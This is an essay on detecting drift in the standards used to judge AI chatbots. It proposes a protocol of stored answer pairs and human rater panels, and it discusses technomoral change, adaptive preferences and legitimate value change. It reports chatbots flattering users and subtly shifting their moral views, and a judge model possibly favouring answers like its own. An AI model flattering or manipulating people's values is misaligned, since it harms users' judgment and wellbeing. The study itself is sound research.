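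Ordinary AI models already work as judges. In Guo and Wolfe's test, GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance meant in that case. A median score of 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI had retired from ChatGPT the month before these results came out, was grading its successors.

A frozen judge like this doesn't adapt, however many flattering answers it reads, but any blind spots it has will also remain. GPT-5 Thinking gave itself the highest score, 89%. That score may be accurate, since its lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking is only about 12 prompts out of 596, but it may also favour answers that resemble its own. Guo and Wolfe reduced this risk by having people check the grading notes against answers that they had labelled themselves. A second frozen judge from another company would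 be a further check.

If a company replaces its judge with each new release, it gets a more capable judge but loses the fixed standard. It can have both by running the frozen judge and the current one on the same stored pairs. When the two begin to disagree more often about, say, candour, people should read the pairs in dispute, because they can't tell from the disagreement alone which judge is better.

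### A protocol

These references compensate for one another's weaknesses fairly well. The proposal below combines them, using illustrative numbers. A company could carry it out, though an independent institute would have less to lose from the result.

The institute stores 100 pairs of answers from dated models. Eighty of them set one value against another, with 20 for each of four conflicts:

- candour against agreeableness
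- leaving a decision to the user against making it for her
- admitting uncertainty against sounding confident
- fairness to an absent person against loyalty to the user

In each of the other 20 pairs, one answer is better in every respect, but only a careful reader will see why. The two answers in a pair are about the same length and cover topics that don't date quickly, such as a quarrel between friends. The institute keeps the pairs private so that no model can train on them.

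Three groups of 100 people judge the pairs every six months. One group is made up of working raters and evaluators, one of people who seldom use AI, and one of people from countries where few people use it. Half of each group returns from the previous round and half is new. The returning members' judgments show whether individuals are changing, and the new members' judgments show whether turnover is changing the group. Each person judges five pairs from each conflict and five of the careful-reading pairs, so nobody sees the same pair twice within two years.

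For each pair of answers, the judge marks each one as acceptable or not, picks the better one, and writes a sentence explaining why. Then the software highlights features that people marked when they stored the pair, such as three compliments or an unsupported claim, and she chooses again. The institute keeps both choices and the reason. The second choice shows whether she had merely overlooked something.

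| What changes between rounds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More answers count as acceptable, but choices within pairs stay the same | The threshold has fallen |
| Choices change, then change back once judges see the highlighted features | Scrutiny has fallen |
| Choices change in one direction and stay changed after the highlighting | Criteria have moved |
| Choices change in both directions about equally | Judges are inconsistent |

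The alarm should depend on the third pattern. A reasonable rule would be to raise it when the share of a group's verdicts favouring the candid answer after the highlighting has changed by at least 10 percentage points since the first round, with little change on the careful-reading pairs. Each group gives 500 verdicts on each conflict per round. If 70% of verdicts favour candour at first and 60% do later, and each person's verdicts are modestly correlated (0.2), the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points. Under the same assumptions, chance alone would produce a change of more than 10 points on at least one of a group's four conflicts in about one round in 25. So before raising the alarm, the institute should repeat the test within a month with new judges.

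The written reasons help to interpret the result. If judges who once wrote "he needed to hear it" now write "too harsh", their criteria have probably changed in line with the numbers. If they write that the advice is out of date, the result reflects the age of the pair.

After an alarm, the institute asks a preserved model and the current one the same few hundred questions, and counts the compliments or admissions of fault in their answers. If the current model has shifted in the same direction as its judges, they have drifted together, which the company's satisfaction scores would have hidden. If only the judges have shifted, the next round of training on their verdicts will probably shift the model the same way. An alarm would show that a standard had changed, but not whether the old one was better.

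### Cost, age and the things nobody stored

The judging is cheap by the standards of AI companies. At four minutes a pair, 300 people would need a total of 500 hours per round, or $10,000 at $20 an hour. Preserved models cost more to run, but the protocol doesn't require public access to them. A company would have to start an old model at most twice a year, to answer a few hundred questions. Anthropic calls keeping the weights a small and low-cost step.

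Ageing is harder to deal with. In ten years, answers from 2026 may look so clumsy that people choose between them on style, or so strange that the choice means nothing. It would be better to keep a core of perhaps 40 pairs permanently, accepting that they will become less natural to judge, and rotate only the rest, with old and new pairs judged side by side for a while so that the results connect. Even with this overlap, replacing a fifth of all the pairs each year would leave none of the originals after five years. Judges whose standards might already have shifted would give each new set its first verdicts, so the store would have a shifting baseline of its own.

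The most serious objection is that values may drift in a way that the stored references don't cover, because nobody thought to include it. Few people in 2021 would have saved pairs about emotional reliance on a chatbot, and OpenAI added its section on that only in 2025. Preserved models are the best protection, because researchers can put a new question to an old model. If they still had the GPT-3 of 2021, they could send it messages from lonely people and compare its replies with those of today's models.

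They still couldn't find out what people in 2021 would have thought of those replies. The institute can reduce this gap a little by saving a random sample of ordinary conversations each year, with the users' consent, and asking its judges what, if anything, bothers them about each one. Most of the answers will be useless, but a worry that is common in 2026 and gone by 2031 would be worth looking into, even if no one had built a pair to test it.

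## When a changed standard is an error and when it is progress

Suppose the proposed institute warns in 2031 that raters, who preferred candid answers in 2026, now prefer agreeable ones, even after the software has pointed out everything they might have missed. Years of chatbot use may have made their judgment worse, or the 2026 raters may have mistaken rudeness for honesty and the 2031 raters know better. The stored verdicts can't show which explanation is right, because each group judged correctly by its own criteria.

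In fisheries, there is good reason to trust the older baseline, since the question is how many fish the sea once held and the older fishers were there to see. We don't have the same reason to trust an older moral standard, because it records what people thought at the time, and they may have been wrong.

### How technology changes morals

Philosophers of technology use the term technomoral change for a change that a technology causes in moral norms, including the norms people use to assess that technology. *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (Swierstra, 2013) gives the example of the contraceptive pill in the Netherlands. Before the pill, most Dutch family doctors discouraged contraceptive devices because the devices were unreliable and the doctors feared sharing responsibility for the abortions that followed when one failed. The pill was reliable, so a doctor who wanted fewer abortions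 now had a reason to recommend it. She reversed her judgment of contraception without changing her view of abortion.

Deeper changes came in the following decades. Sex before marriage became acceptable, and marital rape, which people had earlier considered legally impossible, became a crime. Swierstra doesn't attribute these changes to the pill alone, since the wish for birth control is much older and some Dutch people still live by the morals of the 1950s. He describes morality as a force field in which values compete, and thinks a technology can change which values prevail. In his view, people mostly agree about which values matter but disagree about how much each one matters.

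The doctors' case suggests checking whether a judge may have kept her values and learned new facts before calling her new verdict an error or an improvement. If chatbots are right more often in 2031 than in 2026, raters will have a better reason to accept answers that sound confident. Their choices would change in a consistent direction, and someone using the protocol would probably mistake this for a shift in criteria. The raters' written reasons might be the only evidence of the mistake.

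In *Obesity in 2020*, a 2011 chapter, Swierstra and Keulartz imagine how genetic research might change the way people judge obesity. Their three future histories differ partly in whether the research produces a pill that cures it. In one history without a cure, people learn from genetic tests how to eat and exercise, so being overweight comes to count as a moral failure. Anyone who wants help with medical costs must let society inspect her private life. The narrator, who lives in that future, approves of it and thinks only weak people hope for an obesity pill.

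In the history with a pill, called "The liberation of fun", a different moral view dominates. Swierstra and Keulartz deliberately took no side between these views, so that their own morals would not limit what they could imagine. Their method is good for showing that people in each future could be satisfied with their own standards, but it can't help anyone choose between the futures.

Effective weight-loss drugs have since become available. Räsänen and Ahola-Launonen (2025) argue in *Weighty matters* that offering drugs such as Ozempic as the solution to health problems with social causes makes structural approaches seem less urgent. If so, the drugs may look like a better answer partly because offering them has changed what people expect of health policy.

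Swierstra denies that accepting technomoral change leads to relativism. He argues that technology can improve morals, for instance by making people aware of others their actions affect. He also rejects the claim that morals will simply adapt to whatever technology makes inevitable. He would leave the outcome to open public discussion. That is reasonable for the pill, but chatbots take part in the discussion when people use them to work out what they think.

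### Judging early or judging late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, address the dilemma of judging technologies that change the values people judge them by. Early judges don't know which values later judges will hold, and later judges hold values that the technology has helped to form. Kudina and Verbeek respond by studying moral change while it is happening. They examined online discussions of Google Glass, glasses with a camera and a small display, and found people giving privacy new meanings. To take an invented example, someone who thought of privacy as keeping her letters to herself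 might come to see it as not having to wonder whether a stranger is filming her.

This approach needs less guesswork than a scenario about 2020, and it can be used before the technology is everywhere. Kudina and Verbeek claim only that it offers modest foresight. For chatbots, it would have meant recording how people argued in 2023 about whether a machine should praise them, while many had no settled opinion. But people who argue online about a new gadget are hardly typical, and we can know how the meaning of privacy is changing without knowing whether the new meaning is better.

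Google Glass also shows how the older standard could be mistaken. *Glass Half Empty*, an essay in the *UCLA Law Review*, disputes critics' fear that constant recording would end forgetting. It argues that writing, cameras and email would once have seemed to pose the same threat, and that forgiveness can adapt. It attributes some of the resistance to status quo bias and concludes that privacy law should lag behind technology.

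People got used to cameras, but they would also have done so if privacy had been getting steadily worse and nobody remembered how it used to be. Calling their adaptation progress therefore requires evidence that they are better off, and their lack of complaint is poor evidence of that.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's reversal test is a useful check for status quo bias. Someone who opposes a change in one direction should say whether she would welcome a change in the other. If she opposes both, she needs a reason to think the present level is about right. A rater who objects that chatbots flatter more than they did in 2023 should therefore be able to say why the 2023 amount was acceptable, though she may decide it was already too much.

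New technologies can also leave people unsure what to think. Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors argue that existing accounts of technomoral change leave out this uncertainty and the inquiry that goes with it. They examine the early pregnancy test, the contraceptive pill and brain death. When people notice that their old norms no longer settle a question, they have a chance to investigate it. A slow increase in flattery might never give them that chance, which would be one reason to trust the resulting standard less.

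### Getting used to less

Getting used to something can be a way of putting up with it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, which he formed by adjusting to his circumstances without noticing. Elster distinguished this from learning. A man who has lived in both the country and the city may come to prefer the city because he knows what each is like, and he will still prefer it if he has to move back to the country. If he always prefers the place where he lives, he has only adapted.

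The economist Amartya Sen gave a starker example, from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were an especially deprived group. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum met malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to think about it.

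Sen and Nussbaum could point to hunger and dirty water, which harm people whether or not they object, instead of relying on what these women said they wanted. A taste for flattering chatbots would be suspect for a similar reason if it left someone worse off by a measure that doesn't depend on how much she likes chatbots. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest one such measure, willingness to repair relationships, which was lower in people who received flattering replies. The taste would be more suspect if she had hardly used any other kind of chatbot, or if it had formed without her noticing, as Teng and colleagues believe happened with their participants' moral ratings.

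None of this proves that the taste is mistaken. A musician who goes deaf and comes to love gardening has adapted to a loss, but that doesn't make his love of gardening false. Many chatbot users also have more choice than the fox, since they can ask for blunter answers or switch to another product. If they know what a blunt chatbot is like and still prefer a warm one, their preference looks more like the city-lover's than the fox's.

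### Whether learning the cause discredits the standard

Suppose someone shows the rater good evidence that she likes agreeable answers only because she has used chatbots for five years. She might reply that the cause doesn't matter if agreeable answers really are better. Philosophers have examined this exchange in the debate about evolutionary debunking, which asks whether people should lose confidence in their moral beliefs when they learn that natural selection produced them.

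In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) explain the idea with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you have lost your justification for it, because the pill would have made you believe it whether or not it was true. Philosophers call such a discovery an undercutting defeater.

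The rater's case is less extreme, and invented numbers can illustrate how much evidence her preference could still provide. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that agreeable answers are better. The evaluator also thinks a heavy user has an 80% chance of coming to prefer them if they are better, and a 75% chance if they are not. Learning that one heavy user prefers them should raise the evaluator's confidence only from 50% to about 52%. If the same chances are 60% and 30% for someone who seldom uses chatbots, that person's preference should raise it from 50% to about 67%. The heavy user's preference is therefore very weak evidence that agreeable answers are better, but it isn't evidence that they are worse.

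One objection is that the older standard had causes too. The rater may have disliked flattery in 2023 because her parents distrusted charm, or because she grew up where people speak bluntly. If having a cause discredits a standard, it discredits both of hers and everyone else's. Dale and Saad note that some philosophers reject evolutionary debunking because it would similarly overgeneralize to other beliefs.

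Global arguments target all of someone's moral beliefs, while local ones target only a few. Dale and Saad consider global arguments arguably the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up most of what one believes. A local argument about chatbots would have to show that years of use would have made people like agreeable answers whether or not those answers served them well. It would also have to show that the older dislike of flattery came from something more reliable, such as seeing what flattery does to people. Evidence could count for or against either claim, and the comparison could favour either standard.

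The type of standard also matters. Dale and Saad observe that debunking doesn't undermine etiquette, because people's attitudes determine what counts as good manners, and different attitudes would have made different manners correct. If everyone comes to expect a compliment at the start of an answer, as letter-writers once expected "Dear Sir", the standard has changed and nobody has made a mistake. Whether a chatbot may mislead someone to comfort her seems to be a different kind of question. Some philosophers think all moral facts depend on attitudes, but even they usually mean attitudes that have been corrected in some way, so a judge could still be wrong.

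### Tests of legitimate change

One can ask whether people reached the new standard in an acceptable way, rather than whether it is better. Nora Ammann, in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, argues that AI systems should not change people's values illegitimately or prevent legitimate changes. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, makes the same case in brief. Her examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens attentively until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that instils a love of jazz through drugs and psychological pressure. Finley keeps watching the jazz videos a recommendation system offers, and becomes obsessed.

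All three end up with the same harmless taste, so any fault must lie in how they acquired it. Ammann suggests that the difference is how far each person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have stopped at any time, Elsa could not, and Finley was somewhere in between. Most chatbot users probably resemble Finley. Ammann recognizes that this account is provisional and that upbringing is still a problem for it. A small child has little say in whether her parents teach her to be honest, yet few people would call such teaching illegitimate.

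Asking for **reasons the person can state** is an unreliable test, because a skilful persuader can supply them. The persuading chatbot that Teng and colleagues tested could argue for leniency or for strictness, and anyone it moved could have repeated its arguments as her own reasons. Her explanation might be sincere and even sensible, but which side the chatbot argued had nothing to do with the merits of the case. The test also rules out some good changes, because Daniel could not have said what was valuable about jazz until he had learned to hear it.

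Another proposal is to tell the person what caused the change and ask whether she still endorses it. But someone whose values have changed already holds the new ones when she is asked, so Elsa might well say she is grateful to the cult. Asking the earlier self instead would block many improvements, because people often resist a moral view before they come to hold it.

Repeated endorsement doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a rater gives candour 70% of the weight and each year accepts a cut of five percentage points as a minor adjustment. After eight years, candour has 30% of the weight. She has approved every step, but she would have refused the whole change at the start. This is the same problem as in fisheries, except that it happens within one person rather than across several generations.

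Requiring that a change **survive exposure to rivals** is more demanding. The rater could use a blunt chatbot for a month and then choose again. John Stuart Mill proposed a similar test for pleasures, trusting the verdict of people who had experienced both kinds. He also saw that a capacity for the better kind can die from neglect. A person who values candour may lose her taste for it after a month of warm praise, and that wouldn't make praise better. Prejudices, on the other hand, often survive a great deal of exposure to better views.

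Finally, a change that **served the influencer** deserves scrutiny, but it isn't necessarily an error. If a company earns more when people like long, affectionate conversations, and its users come to like them, it makes sense to ask whether the company trained them to. But a justified change can serve someone's interests too. Swierstra describes how doctors needed a new definition of death, brain death, to transplant organs successfully, because the old one made them wait too long. The new definition's usefulness to transplant surgeons was a reason to examine it carefully, but did not prove it wrong. A harmful change may also benefit nobody, as when a chatbot acquires a political slant by accident.

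These tests fail in different cases, so they are more useful together than alone. Elsa might pass the endorsement test, but she would struggle to pass one that required a year away from the cult. All the tests are indirect ways to check whether the change would have happened even if it had been for the worse.

Researchers could examine that more directly by assigning people chatbots at random, as Lyu and colleagues did with moral theories. Suppose one group uses a warm chatbot for six months and another uses a blunt one. If each group ends up preferring the kind it used, the preferences reflect exposure and are little evidence of which kind is better. If both groups' preferences shift towards candour, even among people who used the warm chatbot, that is some evidence for candour. It would still not be conclusive, since both groups might have shared a bias from the start.

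### Holding standards or letting them move

Companies have to choose a standard before anyone has settled these questions. The best reason to keep the earlier standard is that some mistakes are hard to undo, because people who have come to like a fault won't ask for it to be removed. Another reason is that someone trying to change people's values can easily check whether an attempt worked, while someone protecting those values has the much harder task of telling manipulation from useful argument.

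Present standards contain mistakes, which is the reason to let them change. If a Dutch company had trained a chatbot on the verdicts of ordinary raters in 1955 and then held it to their standards, it would have kept telling wives that a husband could not rape them. Dale and Saad warn that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. A chatbot that defends today's morals to hundreds of millions of people might also slow the arguments through which morals improve, the second danger Ammann identifies.

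How confident a company should be before switching to a new standard depends on how long a mistaken switch would take to undo. As a rough calculation, let p be the probability that the new standard is better, and suppose that following the worse standard does one unit of harm a year. Suppose also that people would take 50 years to undo a mistaken switch, and that the company would know which standard is better if it waited five years. The expected harm is 50(1 − p) from switching now and 5p from waiting, so switching now is better only if p is above about 91%. If people could undo a mistaken switch within five years, anything above 50% would be enough.

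But keeping the old standard can also be hard to undo. If that standard, once built into AI systems, would also last for 50 years, the threshold falls back to 50%. The argument from irreversibility therefore doesn't support a permanent freeze, and it supports waiting only as long as waiting leaves people free to change their minds later.

The answer can also differ between standards. A company can change a chatbot's tone in its next release, so letting people's tastes in tone shift does little harm. Changes to standards that help people notice mistakes need stronger justification. If users stop expecting a chatbot to admit uncertainty, or to leave moral decisions to them, they become less able to discover that the change was bad. While a company is unsure whether a change is progress, it might give the old and new standards each a share of the decision, though someone would still have to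 decide how large each share is. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary approach" to alignment, in the spirit of a moral parliament where competing views are represented.

### Judges who are only partly independent

Every test of legitimacy needs a judge, whose own idea of legitimate influence may also have changed. People who grow up asking chatbots for moral advice may see that advice as an ordinary part of making up their own minds, while their grandparents would have called it interference. Checking their judgment requires another judge, who has also been influenced and whose judgment would need checking in turn, without end.

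Even a perfect account of what people would have valued if AI had never existed would not stop the regress, because television, advertising and their parents' prejudices would still have influenced them. A reply in the online discussion *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* says that such an account will become harder to give as people and AI systems become more entangled, and that what counts as corruption in one ethical system counts as improvement in another.

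But if the regress ruled out all judgment, it would have done so long before chatbots. The people who opposed slavery were also shaped by outside influences. People can correct one another because they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time about whether a change is an improvement. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 78% of the time. If all three take their opinions from one chatbot that is right 70% of the time, the majority is no better than the chatbot. If all three follow the chatbot in half of the cases and judge independently in the rest, the majority is right about 74% of the time, so half the benefit of independence remains.

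The calculation is less encouraging when the shared influence is a steady bias. When all three judges follow the chatbot, they will agree on its mistakes, and adding more judges like them will only make those mistakes look better supported. A judge outside that influence is more useful, even if she has other biases. She might seldom use AI, or come from a tradition that distrusts praise for its own reasons. She may be wrong when she disagrees with the regular raters, but the disagreement gives both sides a reason to explain their judgments.
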